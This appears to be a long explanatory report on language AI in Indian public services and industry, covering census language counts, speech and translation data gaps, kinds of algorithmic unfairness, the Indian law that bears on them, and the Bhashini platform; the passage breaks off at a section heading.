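# Language AI in India's public services and industry, and the fairness duties that follow

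## India's languages, its language AI and the meaning of fairness

Language AI is software that processes speech or text, for example to transcribe recordings, translate, match names or answer questions. Researchers call the field natural language processing (NLP). In India, ministries, state governments, courts, election officials and companies now use it in many of the country's languages, often to reach people who read little or speak no English. Whether it treats people fairly depends on whose words it gets wrong and what they lose as a result. This depends partly on how India counts its languages, because the official categories shape which kinds of speech developers collect and test.

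### Who counts as a Hindi speaker

The Eighth Schedule of India's Constitution lists 22 languages, known as the scheduled languages, which the government has a duty to use and promote. The list began with 14. Amendments added Sindhi in 1967, Konkani, Manipuri and Nepali in 1992, and Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali in 2004, according to The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* (2022). There are no set criteria for adding a language. The Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Inclusion of Languages in Eighth Schedule* (2025), told Parliament that two committees had tried to write them, in 1996 and 2003, without reaching a conclusion. The number of speakers does not decide inclusion either, since Sanskrit is on the list with 24,821 speakers, while Bhili, with 10.4 million, is not.

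The speaker figures come from the 2011 census. Enumerators asked for each person's mother tongue and were told to record the answer as given, without judging whether it was a dialect of another language. They recorded 19,569 different names. Census officials then reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues, set aside 1,474 names as unclassified, and arrived at 121 languages, 22 scheduled and 99 non-scheduled. The official report, *Language* (2018), from the Office of the Registrar General, India, names only the 270 mother tongues with at least 10,000 speakers each. By this count, 96.7% of Indians have a scheduled language as their mother tongue.

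The census counts 528 million people as Hindi speakers, about 44% of the population, but only 322 million of them named Hindi as their mother tongue. The rest named one of 55 other mother tongues that the report lists under Hindi, or a smaller one that it groups under "Others". The largest of these is Bhojpuri, with 50.6 million speakers, while Chhattisgarhi has 16.2 million.

The census grouped Chhattisgarhi and Bhojpuri under Hindi at different times. According to Outlook India's *How Grouping Of Languages Inflated Number Of Hindi Speakers*, the 1961 census already included Chhattisgarhi and nine other mother tongues under Hindi, while Bhojpuri belonged to a separate "Bihari" group. In 1971 the census office moved the Bihari, Rajasthani and Pahari groups under Hindi. Hindi's share of the population rose from 30.4% to 37.0%, although the share of people who named Hindi itself stayed at 28%.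 Parliament had resolved in 1968 to extend the use of Hindi in the central government's work, and Outlook India reads the regrouping as part of that policy. The census office said the regrouping followed "the usual linguistic methods".

Linguists do not all accept what the census counts as Hindi. Ganesh Devy, who founded a research organisation for Indian languages, told the German broadcaster DW that Bhojpuri is "a different language", whereas the Home Ministry in 2018 called it "a major variety of Hindi". Linguistics alone probably cannot decide the question. The India Forum points out that if mutual comprehension were the test, Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi would be a single language, while Rajasthani and Kumauni, which the census puts under Hindi, would be separate languages. Maithili was also grouped under Hindi until it became a scheduled language, although the way people spoke had not changed.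 The linguist Ayesha Kidwai (2024) says the language count has been in "an enduring crisis of credibility" since 1971. Between 1971 and 2011, the number of raw answers grew from about 3,000 to 19,569, while the number of languages in the official count rose only from 105 to 121.

Newer figures are some way off. The next census is under way in parts of the country, and enumerators will go door to door in most of the rest from January 25 to February 28, 2027 (Ranjan, *Census 2027*, 2026). The questionnaire covers mother tongue and other languages known (The Pioneer, *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste*, 2026).

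Because of this grouping, an agency that uses the official list to plan its language AI may believe that supporting Hindi serves all 528 million people counted as Hindi speakers, though some 200 million of them named another mother tongue. Many of these people also speak Hindi, and many need it, since it is the language of schools and offices across northern and central India. But they may well describe a crop disease or a missing pension over the phone in the language they speak at home.

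### What the software does

Speech recognition turns spoken words into text. Developers train a model on recordings paired with transcripts until it can transcribe new recordings. Machine translation converts text from one language into another, and models learn it mainly from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Transliteration writes a word in another script, keeping its sound rather than its meaning, as when a clerk spells a Bengali name in Latin letters. There are usually several reasonable spellings, which complicates name matching, the task of deciding whether two written names belong to the same person. Large language models, which power chatbots, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

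A voice helpline may use several language technologies in sequence. Software first identifies the caller's language and passes the audio to a recogniser for that language. A translation system may then put the transcript into English or Hindi for a large language model, which drafts an answer. The answer is translated back into the caller's language and read out by a synthetic voice. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early mistake can affect every later stage. Bhashini, the national platform of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, supplies several of these components to other services.

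The first stage is already unreliable for many Indian languages. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) describes a language identifier built at the Central Institute of Indian Languages and compares it with existing systems. The tests covered 23 languages, the scheduled languages plus Indian English, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had labels for only 15 of them. The institute's model covers all 23 but not Chhattisgarhi, whose speakers the census counts as Hindi speakers. One set of trials used Chhattisgarhi, along with music and eight non-Indian languages, as an example of sound outside all the model's categories.

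Much of the trouble comes from a shortage of recordings. According to *Dialect Matters* (2026), most speech resources for Indian languages cover a small set of standardised languages, with dialects underrepresented or absent. Prasanta Kumar Ghosh, an engineer at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, told the institute's magazine, Kernel, that some agencies abroad sold Indian speech data for thousands of euros (*Our Languages, Our Data*, 2023). His team set out to collect its own, including in Bhojpuri, Maithili, Magahi and Chhattisgarhi. In VAANI, one of the team's projects, funded by Google, people in each district describe pictures in their home language, and the team records whatever name they give that language.

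Even this effort has produced an uneven collection. *VAANI* (2026) lists 14,868 hours of Hindi, 482 of Bhojpuri, 469 of Maithili and 409 of Chhattisgarhi. Based on the 2011 census, that is about 46 hours for every million people who named Hindi as their mother tongue, and fewer than 10 for every million Bhojpuri speakers. Only 25 hours of the Bhojpuri have transcripts, which developers ordinarily need to train a recogniser. The gap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some people who speak Bhojpuri at home will tell a stranger that they speak Hindi. Official status does not guarantee data either. In the training material that Fernandes and Choudhary assembled, Urdu, with 51 million speakers, had 691 hours, and Maithili, with fewer than 14 million, had 2,143.

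### Three kinds of unfairness

People use "bias" for several different wrongs, and they call for different evidence.

One kind of unfairness is the wrongful refusal of a benefit or a right. In 2020 an Indian news outlet reported that a woman from Assam had her online job application rejected because of her surname, Chutia. Chutia is the name of her community, but elsewhere in India it is a term of abuse. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) cite the case in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. A single case like this is enough to show that something went wrong, because the person, the decision and the loss can all be identified.

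A service gap is a difference between groups in how well the same system works for them. In an example from Fernandes and Choudhary, a helpline sends a Maithili call to a Hindi recogniser, which makes every later step worse. The caller repeats herself, gets an answer to a different question, and perhaps hangs up, although nobody has refused her service. One bad call proves little because recognisers sometimes fail for everyone, so showing a service gap requires comparing error rates across many speakers whose group is known.

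The remaining kind is output that demeans or stereotypes people. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*, found that a model that rates the mood of text gave more negative scores when the text contained words such as "Dalit" or "Muslim". Such output can do harm even when no decision is based on it, and a system that writes flawless Hindi may still produce it.

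One kind of unfairness can lead to another. A service gap becomes a wrongful refusal when an official rejects a claim because of a faulty transcript, and a model that rates the word "Dalit" as negative could also lead to wrongful refusals if someone used it to sort complaints. Distinguishing them still matters for testing, because an agency can show that its recogniser is equally accurate for every district without testing what its chatbot writes about caste.

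### What names and dialects reveal

Research on fairness in the United States has concentrated on race and gender. In India, people face disadvantage based on caste, religion, region, gender, disability and class, among other things. Caste is an inherited, ranked social identity. Dalits, at the bottom of the hierarchy, make up about 17% of the population, and most belong to the Scheduled Castes. Adivasis, or indigenous peoples, make up about 8% and mostly belong to the Scheduled Tribes. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are constitutional lists of historically oppressed groups entitled to special protection. Another 40% or so of the population belong to the "Other Backward Classes", an official category of other disadvantaged castes. Muslims make up about 14% of the population. People from the north-eastern states make up about 4% and face racist abuse elsewhere in the country.

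A system can treat people differently by caste or religion even if its data has no column for either. An Indian reader will immediately recognise the background suggested by a surname such as Banerjee or Khan, and software trained on text by Indian writers can pick up the same associations. Sambasivan and colleagues list surname, neighbourhood, occupation and language among the signs of caste, and name, language and clothing among those of religion. Mother tongue can also indicate region and class, and unusual speech patterns can indicate a disability. Because language AI works directly on names and speech, deleting the caste field from a database does not remove signals such as the accent in a recording.

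According to The India Forum, forms of speech that only lower castes or classes use tend to be treated as dialects, regardless of how much they differ from the standard language. If developers then collect data mainly in the standard language, the resulting gap in performance may look purely linguistic but will probably also follow caste and class lines. Average results for each language would hide this gap.

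These signs are also unreliable, which makes testing harder. One researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike suggests wealth in a village but very little in Mumbai. Many postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. American researchers can use large public files of names from their census, but Sambasivan and colleagues found no comparable collection of Indian names for fairness tests.

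### The study that began the debate

The argument about fair AI in India largely starts with that 2021 paper by five researchers at Google. They interviewed 36 experts, including computer scientists, activists, lawyers and social scientists, all with at least ten years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also examined Indian deployments, news reports and policy documents going back to 2009, when the national biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, began.

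Their main finding is that conventional fairness tests rely on assumptions that often fail in India. Such a test sorts the people affected by a system's recorded decisions into groups, compares the error rates and adjusts the model until the difference shrinks. This assumes that each record corresponds to one person, but women in India often borrow phones, and male heads of household may answer surveys on their behalf, so a man's answers are recorded as a woman's. It also assumes that everyone affected is in the data, but half the population had no internet access at the time, and women, rural people and Adivasis made up most of that half. The tester also has to know people's groups and get access to the system, and interviewees said both were difficult.

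Fairness depends on institutions as much as on data. Several American cities and companies banned or paused facial recognition after researchers demonstrated its racial and gender errors. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute this to public datasets, freedom-of-information laws, companies that respond to reports of bias, officials who follow technology policy, and a press that pursues the subject. Their interviewees saw little of this in India. They said journalists covered product launches more than harms, and companies often took up a complaint only after an activist contacted their staff directly.

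The paper therefore warns that correcting a model's outputs for India "can be window dressing". Police in eight states, for example, used a facial recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. The paper proposes an agenda with three parts. Researchers should fit data and tests to Indian conditions, which includes checking language models for caste bias and taking account of reservations, the constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups. Affected communities should help to define the problems and design the systems, with interfaces that work on cheap phones and don't require reading. And the country needs people in the press, the courts and civil society who can hold developers to account, along with openness about datasets and failures.

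The study is much better evidence for the assumptions behind fairness tests than for how often Indian systems go wrong. It tested no system, and the interviewees, who all spoke in English, were mostly reporting on other people's experience. The researchers chose them for their work with people whom institutions had failed, so they would have seen more failures than successes.

### Why public use raises the stakes

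Governments have good reason to use this technology. Kernel quotes an estimate that barely 10% of Indians are conversant in English, and in many rural areas people travel long distances just to deposit a cheque or ask about a pesticide. A mediocre voice service in Bhojpuri may be a real improvement on a form in Hindi. It is fair to compare the new service with what people had before, provided that they can still use the old one.

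But errors in a public rollout can do more harm, because they can affect many people who have no alternative service. A fault affecting one Bhojpuri speaker in a hundred would reach about 500,000 people. A customer whose bank's chatbot cannot understand her may be able to change banks, but there is only one electoral roll and one court with jurisdiction over a case. Customers who leave a business also signal that something is wrong, whereas a state agency that loses the same people can record the loss as lower demand.

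The people most likely to need to complain about an automated decision find it hardest to do so. Someone with little schooling or money may not know that software played a part in a decision, let alone how to contest it. Interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that automated systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to sort out such problems. When a central server stops a welfare payment, one interviewee said, communities "don't even know what has gone wrong". Many interviewees preferred an older Indian practice, the social audit, in which villagers check official documents at a public hearing. A social audit requires records that residents can follow and an official who has to attend and explain them.

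## What Indian law requires of public bodies and companies

India has no AI statute yet, although the government has announced one. But the Constitution, disability law and the right to information still bind public bodies that use AI, so a pension office has the same duties under them whether software or a clerk answers its calls. A data protection law will add to these duties when its main provisions take effect in May 2027. Companies have far fewer duties, mostly under statutes that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

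### Equality and fair procedure

Article 14 of the Constitution forbids the State to deny any person equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. Article 15(1) forbids it to discriminate against citizens "on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth". Article 21 allows the State to deprive people of life or personal liberty only by a procedure established by law. "The State" here includes the central and state governments, local authorities and other bodies under government control. An agency still has these duties when it hires a contractor to run its helpline.

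Courts applying Article 14 usually ask whether the people a rule treats differently really are different, and whether that difference is rationally connected to the rule's purpose. Since *Shayara Bano v Union of India* (2017), they can also strike down a law for being "manifestly arbitrary". Neither test is hard for a government to pass if it can give a sensible reason for what it did.

Article 21 matters more to someone who has lost a benefit. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the procedure for depriving a person of life or personal liberty must be fair, just and reasonable, and in *Olga Tellis* (1985) it held that the right to life includes livelihood. Under the rules of natural justice in administrative law, an official who plans to take something away from a person must ordinarily tell her the case against her, let her answer it and give reasons for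 the decision. If software has matched a widow's name to a car owner's and an official proposes to stop her rations, she needs to know which record the software matched so that she can explain that the car owner is someone else.

In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to carry out field checks on about 1.9 million ration cards that the state had cancelled since 2016. A petitioner had complained that the state relied on computer checks and did not give families notice. The Court made the order without relying on a theory of algorithmic fairness. Fair procedure is also at issue in the litigation over West Bengal's voter roll.

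These rules work best against wrongful refusals, because a refusal is a decision that can be contested. Someone affected by a service gap has no such decision to challenge and would need to rely on equality law.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Nitisha*

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or system that looks neutral harms a protected group. The leading Indian judgment is *Lt. Col. Nitisha & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors.* (2021), written by Justice Chandrachud. Women army officers on short-term commissions had won the right to be considered for permanent ones, and the army then assessed them by criteria that it described as the same for both sexes. One was a standard of medical fitness. Men had met it when the army considered them in their fifth or tenth year of service. Many of the women had to meet it in their forties or later, because the army had refused to consider them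 at the usual time. The army also relied on old performance reports, which superiors had written when the women had no prospect of a permanent career. The Court found that these criteria discriminated indirectly and ordered the army to reconsider the women.

Justice Chandrachud took a two-step test from the Canadian Supreme Court's decision in *Fraser v Canada*. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Court Recognises Indirect Discrimination, Strikes Down Army's Gender Discriminatory Promotion Practices*, a court first asks whether the measure disproportionately affects a particular group, and then whether it has the effect of "reinforcing, perpetuating or exacerbating disadvantage". If so, the court considers whether the measure is necessary and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Claimants do not have to prove intent to discriminate. They may use statistics but do not have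 to, and there is no numerical threshold.

The judgment therefore applies unusually well to software. According to Live Law's *Lt. Col. Nitisha vs Union of India*, the Court distinguished individual acts of discrimination from "the impersonal workings of institutions and structures". A speech recogniser can fail Maithili speakers even if nobody at the agency dislikes them.

The Court considered indirect discrimination again in *Sukanya Shantha v Union of India* (2024), when it struck down prison rules that gave cleaning work to oppressed castes. It treated some rules as direct discrimination and others as indirect, because they referred to people's habits or customary work instead of naming a caste. Software that sorts people by surname or neighbourhood could raise the same issue.

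### The test applied to a Maithili helpline

Suppose a state government runs a telephone helpline for old-age pensions. Callers describe a problem, software transcribes it, and the system opens a complaint if it can identify the scheme and the caller. Otherwise it asks her to repeat herself and, after three attempts, ends the call. Out of 1,000 Hindi calls, 80 end without a complaint. Out of 1,000 Maithili calls, 240 do. (The helpline and its figures are invented.)

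A claimant would do better to challenge the agency's practice of sending all calls through the recogniser and dropping those it cannot process than the recogniser's accuracy, since no law gives anyone a right to a particular word error rate. The practice is a rule in the ordinary sense, and the agency can change it.

The claimant has good evidence of disproportionate effect, because Maithili speakers' calls fail three times as often. The agency would answer that these callers have worse reception or ask about more complicated problems. It could test this by comparing calls from the same districts about the same scheme. If the agency has not recorded callers' languages, she can still rely on *Nitisha*'s rule that statistics are optional, and bring recordings of failed calls and testimony from the callers. A court would probably be more cautious with twenty witnesses than with 2,000 logged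 calls, but it could not dismiss the claim merely for lack of figures.

At the second step, the court would look at what callers lose and who they are. An elderly woman who cannot report a missing pension may have to pay for a bus to the district office, or go without the money. If Maithili callers are on average poorer and less schooled than Hindi callers, the helpline adds to an existing disadvantage, but this would need to be proved. Maithili has a long literary tradition and many prosperous speakers, so a court may not accept that its speakers are a disadvantaged group in the way that women in the army were.

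The agency would then have to justify the practice. It might say that a helpline in imperfect Maithili is better than none, and that improvement takes time and recordings. Both may be true, but the agency could pass a call to a human operator after the second failed attempt, or save the recording for a clerk to play back the next morning. Neither measure costs much or requires a better recogniser. The claimant's best argument is probably that these alternatives exist. The judgment framed this part of the test around whether a criterion is needed for "successful job performance", so a court would have to adapt it to a public service.

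The argument's main weakness is that Article 15(1) does not list language. Because Article 29(2), on admission to state-funded educational institutions, names religion, race, caste and language, a government lawyer would say that the Constitution's drafters left language out of Article 15 on purpose.

The claimant could rely on Article 14 instead, which has no list of protected grounds. *Indirect discrimination and substantive equality in Nitisha*, a peer-reviewed note, reads the judgment as recognising indirect discrimination under both articles. But it criticises the Court's reasoning as inconsistent with the Court's own insights and says that the reasoning creates barriers for later claims. Without a listed ground, a judge may also fall back on the easier question of whether the agency acted rationally. Starting with the language that most callers speak is rational, but the agency would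 find it harder to defend doing nothing for two years after learning of a threefold gap.

Alternatively, she could connect language to a listed ground. Maithili speakers mostly come from one region, which suggests place of birth, although the Supreme Court held in *D. P. Joshi* (1955) that residence is different from place of birth. If women in the area are less likely than men to speak Hindi, the helpline may discriminate indirectly by sex. If it works for the Maithili of educated upper castes but fails on the speech of Dalit labourers, she has a much stronger claim, based on caste. The word "only" in Article 15 is another obstacle. In *Air India v Nergesh Meerza* (1981), the Court read it as allowing rules that combined sex with some other factor, but Justice Chandrachud rejected that reading in *Navtej Singh Johar* (2018).

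These requirements make the choice of test data a legal matter. If an agency records only the language of each call, neither it nor a claimant can find out whether the system works worse for callers of a particular caste or sex.

### Language rights

The Constitution's language provisions are of limited help. Under Article 347, the President may direct a state to recognise a language officially if a substantial proportion of its people want this, but is not required to, and an individual cannot demand it. Article 350A asks states and local authorities to try to provide primary schooling in the mother tongue for children of linguistic minorities. It could be relevant to a dispute about reading software that works only in Hindi, but not to one about a pension helpline.

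Article 350 is more useful because it entitles every person to submit a grievance to any central or state authority in any language used in the Union or in that state. It covers unscheduled languages such as Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi as well as the 22 scheduled languages, which include Maithili. If the helpline is the only practical way to complain about a pension, dropping Maithili calls arguably violates the article. However, Article 350 does not require a reply in the same language, and a court might find that an agency complies if it accepts letters in Maithili. The article is also outside the chapter on fundamental rights, so a claimant relying on it alone would go to a High Court and could not petition the Supreme Court directly under Article 32.

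The Official Languages Act of 1963 mostly concerns Hindi and English. It requires the central government to use both for documents such as general orders, rules, notifications and contracts. The Act's 1976 rules require central government offices to reply in Hindi to letters written in Hindi, but there is no equivalent requirement for letters in Maithili.

The limits of this became clear in 2020, when the government published draft rules on environmental impact assessment for public comment. The Delhi High Court ordered the government to translate the draft into the scheduled languages so that the people affected could respond. The government contested the order, arguing that the law required publication only in Hindi and English. Machine translation has since made such orders much cheaper to obey, at least for languages in which it works well.

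Under the right to information law, an applicant may write her request in English, Hindi or the official language of the area. If she cannot write, the information officer must help put her spoken request into writing. When public authorities publish information on their own initiative, they must take the local language into account.

### Disability and digital access

Disability law is more demanding than any of these language provisions. The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act of 2016 defines discrimination by "purpose or effect" and counts the denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. An otherwise discriminatory act is lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The disabilities listed in the Act include deafness, cerebral palsy, and speech and language disability, such as aphasia after a stroke. A voice-only helpline shuts out deaf people,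 and a speech recogniser trained on typical speech may fail someone with slurred speech even if it handles Hindi well. People excluded in these ways can claim under the Act without first proving that they belong to a group that Article 15 protects.

For years the government's accessibility standards were treated as advice. In *Rajive Raturi v Union of India* (2024), a case that a blind petitioner began in 2005, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that contained them. The Court held that the Act required the government to make binding rules, but the government had issued guidelines instead. It gave the government three months to write mandatory minimum standards in consultation with disabled people, and allowed guidelines that go further. Mandatory standards matter for procurement because an official can reject software that fails them, but may feel obliged to accept software that ignores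 a recommendation.

In *Pragya Prasun v Union of India* (2025), the Supreme Court held that digital access is part of the right to life under Article 21. Survivors of acid attacks could not complete the online identity checks that banks and phone companies use, because the software required them to blink to prove they were alive and present. A blind petitioner brought a related case. The Court issued 20 directions. Among other things, services must offer alternatives to blinking, undergo accessibility audits, include disabled people in testing, keep paper-based checks available and provide human review when an application fails for accessibility reasons.

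The directions concern disabled people, but the Court also described rural people, the elderly, the poor and linguistic minorities as groups that the digital divide excludes. A Maithili speaker could cite this passage to support a claim under Article 21, which has no list of protected grounds. Such a claim would extend the judgment, since the Court made no order about language. It may still be a better route than *Nitisha*, and the judgment's remedies (a person to turn to, an alternative channel, testing with the people concerned) are the ones most needed by a caller whom the system has failed.

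### Data protection

A recording of a pensioner's call is personal data, as are the transcript and the pension number in it. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates how organisations handle such data, but most of the Act has yet to take effect. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) brings the Act into force in three stages.

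| Start date | Provisions |
|---|---|
| November 13, 2025 | Definitions; creation of the Data Protection Board; the change to the Right to Information Act |
| November 13, 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
| May 13, 2027 | Consent notices; rules for State benefits; accuracy; access and correction; the algorithm check; exemptions; penalties |

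The government considered an earlier compliance date for the largest data holders, according to Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*. But in mid-November 2026, Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* still gave May 2027 as the start of the wider duties and penalties.

From then on, an organisation will normally need consent to process personal data. People must be able to read the request in English or any scheduled language, as EY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025) explains. The scheduled languages include Maithili but not Bhojpuri.

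The State may process personal data without obtaining new consent when it provides a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. According to DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules*, either the person must have previously consented or the data must be in a State database that the government has notified for the purpose. The agency must then follow standards in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). It may use only the data it needs, must make "reasonable efforts" to keep it complete, accurate and consistent, and must tell the person about the processing and give her a contact who can answer questions. The standards do not specify a language for that message.

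The accuracy standard is directly relevant to language AI. If a recogniser changes a pensioner's surname to a different one and the agency stores it, the agency holds inaccurate data about her. The Act itself sets a stricter standard by requiring an organisation to ensure that data is accurate when it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person. Neither standard helps someone whose call failed, because the agency then has no record of her complaint that could be inaccurate.

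The remedies also have a gap. The Act gives the rights to see and correct data to people who have consented to its processing, and the Rules direct requests to the organisation "to whom she has previously given consent". If an agency takes a widow's details from a notified register without asking her, she may have no right under this Act to find out what it holds. But the Rules also require the agency to tell her how to exercise her rights, which suggests that their drafters assumed she had some. A court or the Board will have to resolve this question.

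The Rules' closest equivalent to an algorithm audit applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government designates because of, for example, the volume and sensitivity of their data. Each year they must assess the effects of their processing, undergo an audit and send the main findings to the Board. They must also check that their technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are "not likely to pose a risk to the rights of Data Principals", the people whose data they hold. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that a later order clarified the audit duties.

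It is doubtful that this check covers a service gap. It applies to software that hosts, displays, modifies, stores or shares personal data, or performs similar operations, and the list does not mention making decisions. The relevant rights may be only those in the Act, such as the right to correction, and not the right to equality. The Rules do not require a company to compare groups or publish the results, so a designated company could comply fully without testing its recogniser on Maithili.

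Exemptions narrow the Act further. The central government can exempt any State agency from the whole Act for reasons such as security or public order. Courts and other bodies with judicial, quasi-judicial or regulatory functions are exempt from most of the duties when they need the data for those functions. State agencies generally do not have to erase data on request. In *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, Chakravarty (2026) criticises both the exemptions and the power to process data without consent. The constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Puttaswamy* (2017), still applies to exempt agencies. It requires any intrusion to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate method, but people have to go to court to enforce it.

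The Act also has no one to enforce it yet. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments as of November 14, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Courts have nevertheless been referring litigants to the Board, according to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026). When penalties begin, they will go to the government, and the Act provides no compensation for the person harmed.

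### The right to information

One part of the data protection law that is already in force makes public bodies harder to examine. The Right to Information Act of 2005 lets citizens request records from public authorities. It used to exempt personal information if disclosure had no connection to a public activity or would invade someone's privacy without justification, and even then an officer could release it in the larger public interest. Since November 2025 the exemption has covered all personal information. Another section still allows an authority to release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm, so Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* slightly overstates the change when it describes it as a bar on disclosing personal information about public officials even when disclosure would serve the public interest. But applicants now face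 refusal by default and have to argue for release.

The amendment should not affect requests for a helpline's failure rate by language or district, because those figures are not personal information. It may well affect requests for the names of people the software rejected, or of the official who approved the software. It could also hamper social audits, which depend on lists of named beneficiaries. The Act still requires authorities to publish details of the beneficiaries of subsidy programmes, and it is unclear how that duty fits with the wider exemption. If a private vendor supplied the software, an authority may also withhold its test results as a commercial secret, unless the public interest justifies disclosure.

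The Supreme Court is considering challenges to the amendment. At a hearing in August 2026, Justice Bagchi asked whether there can be a blanket prohibition or whether Parliament must take "a proportionate approach", as Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*. In October, the Court issued notice on another petition and listed it with the others for November 17, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

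### Which duties reach companies

Articles 14 and 15(1) bind only the State, and India has no general law against discrimination by private businesses. The main constitutional exception is Article 15(2), which forbids anyone to restrict a citizen's access to shops, public restaurants, hotels and places of public entertainment on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. In *Indian Medical Association v Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court read "shops" to include private providers of services. An online lender that turned away customers with Muslim surnames might therefore violate Article 15(2), although its application to apps and to indirect discrimination is untested.

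Caste law applies more clearly to private conduct. Article 17 abolishes untouchability for everyone, and the Protection of Civil Rights Act of 1955 makes it an offence to refuse goods or services on that ground. Companies can be liable under it. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 punishes, among other things, intentional insults meant to humiliate a member of these groups in public view, and words that promote hatred against them. Both are criminal statutes, aimed at what people do deliberately or because of caste. A chatbot has no intention in law, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person at the company did. That might be possible if managers knew about abusive output and chose to keep it, but the statutes are poorly suited to accidental bias from training data.

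The disability statute covers private establishments as well as government ones, and the directions in *Pragya Prasun* reach private banks and phone companies through their regulators. Companies will also have to follow the data protection law from May 2027, but they can't use the special route it gives the State for providing benefits. Until then, an older provision of the Information Technology Act lets people seek compensation from a company whose negligent security exposes sensitive data. That provision doesn't cover how well the company's software understands them.

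Consumer law is the most accessible remedy for an ordinary customer. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, she can complain of a "deficiency", meaning that a service falls short of what the law requires or what the company undertook to provide. If an insurer advertises claims by phone in Maithili and its system cannot process Maithili, she has a case, and customers with the same complaint can bring it together. But the Act excludes services provided free of charge, which probably rules out most free chatbots. A shopping app that offers voice ordering only in Hindi, and never claimed to do more, can also repeatedly fail Maithili speakers without breaking any of these laws, unless the failures also follow caste, disability or another protected ground.

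## Bhashini and the farmers' helplines

An Indian ministry that opens a helpline in ten languages can connect it to Bhashini instead of building its own language software. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the platform in July 2022. According to Digital India, a division of the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company under MeitY, runs it. Two services for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra and Bharat-VISTAAR, are among its most visible uses.

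### What Bhashini supplies

Bhashini's models are based mostly on outside research. More than 70 research institutes helped develop them, according to the Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. The platform's data includes 246 million pairs of translated sentences. Members of the public contribute recordings and text through the Bhashadaan scheme. Since March 2026, the platform has also hosted open models from Sarvam, an Indian AI company. The government also runs separate projects, such as Adi Vaani for tribal languages, which the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) lists alongside Bhashini.

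Bhashini's models and datasets are open to the public, so a researcher can test one of its speech recognisers on speakers from any district. This is an advantage over most commercial software. But a helpline also has its own menus, databases and prompts, which outsiders cannot download.

By March 2026, Bhashini had over 350 models, supported more than 500 government websites and processed over 15 million inferences a day, according to News On AIR's *BHASHa INterface for India- BHASHINI enables availability of advanced AI models* (2026). An inference is one run of one model. A single spoken question can take four or five, so the number of daily users must be well below 15 million.

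The platform handles 36 Indian languages as text and 23 as speech. It also handles more than 35 international languages. At least 13 of the Indian languages have text support but no voice, which is little use to people who cannot read, and many other Indian languages have no support in either form. The member of Parliament whose question prompted the ministry's answer had asked specifically about Bishnupriya Manipuri, an unscheduled language of southern Assam. The answer described work on Assamese and Bengali but did not mention Bishnupriya Manipuri.

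### New users in 2026

In 2026, several public bodies agreed to start using Bhashini or to use it more. In June, Bhashini signed an agreement with the Government e-Marketplace, the portal where public bodies buy goods and services. The partners plan translation, voice bots and a glossary of procurement terms, according to IANS's *New govt initiative to boost multilingual access across public procurement ecosystem* (2026). A small manufacturer who reads only Gujarati could then register as a seller without paying an agent to fill in the forms.

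In August NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, signed a statement of intent covering its own digital services (IANS, *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery*, 2026). The think tank already uses a Bhashini-based tool to write minutes of meetings. In October Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, said the state should use Bhashini to make its 700-plus citizen services more accessible (Webindia123, *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages*, 2026). He was speaking at a workshop for officials, and his remark is best read as a plan. Karnataka is a hard test for Bhashini because many of its people speak Tulu, Beary, Urdu or Telugu rather than Kannada.

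At JIPMER, a large public hospital in Puducherry, doctors can dictate case histories, ward notes and discharge instructions into the record system. IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) describes a similar tool for army doctors and how the All India Institute of Medical Sciences uses Bhashini to help doctors and patients who speak different languages communicate.

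A farmer who calls a helpline on a basic phone hears only the answer, so if the software has misheard the question, the farmer has to work this out from a reply that may sound sensible. A doctor who dictates a note can read the transcript and correct it before saving it. The same speech recogniser can therefore be safe enough for a hospital's notes but a poor choice for a helpline.

### Why the government wants one platform

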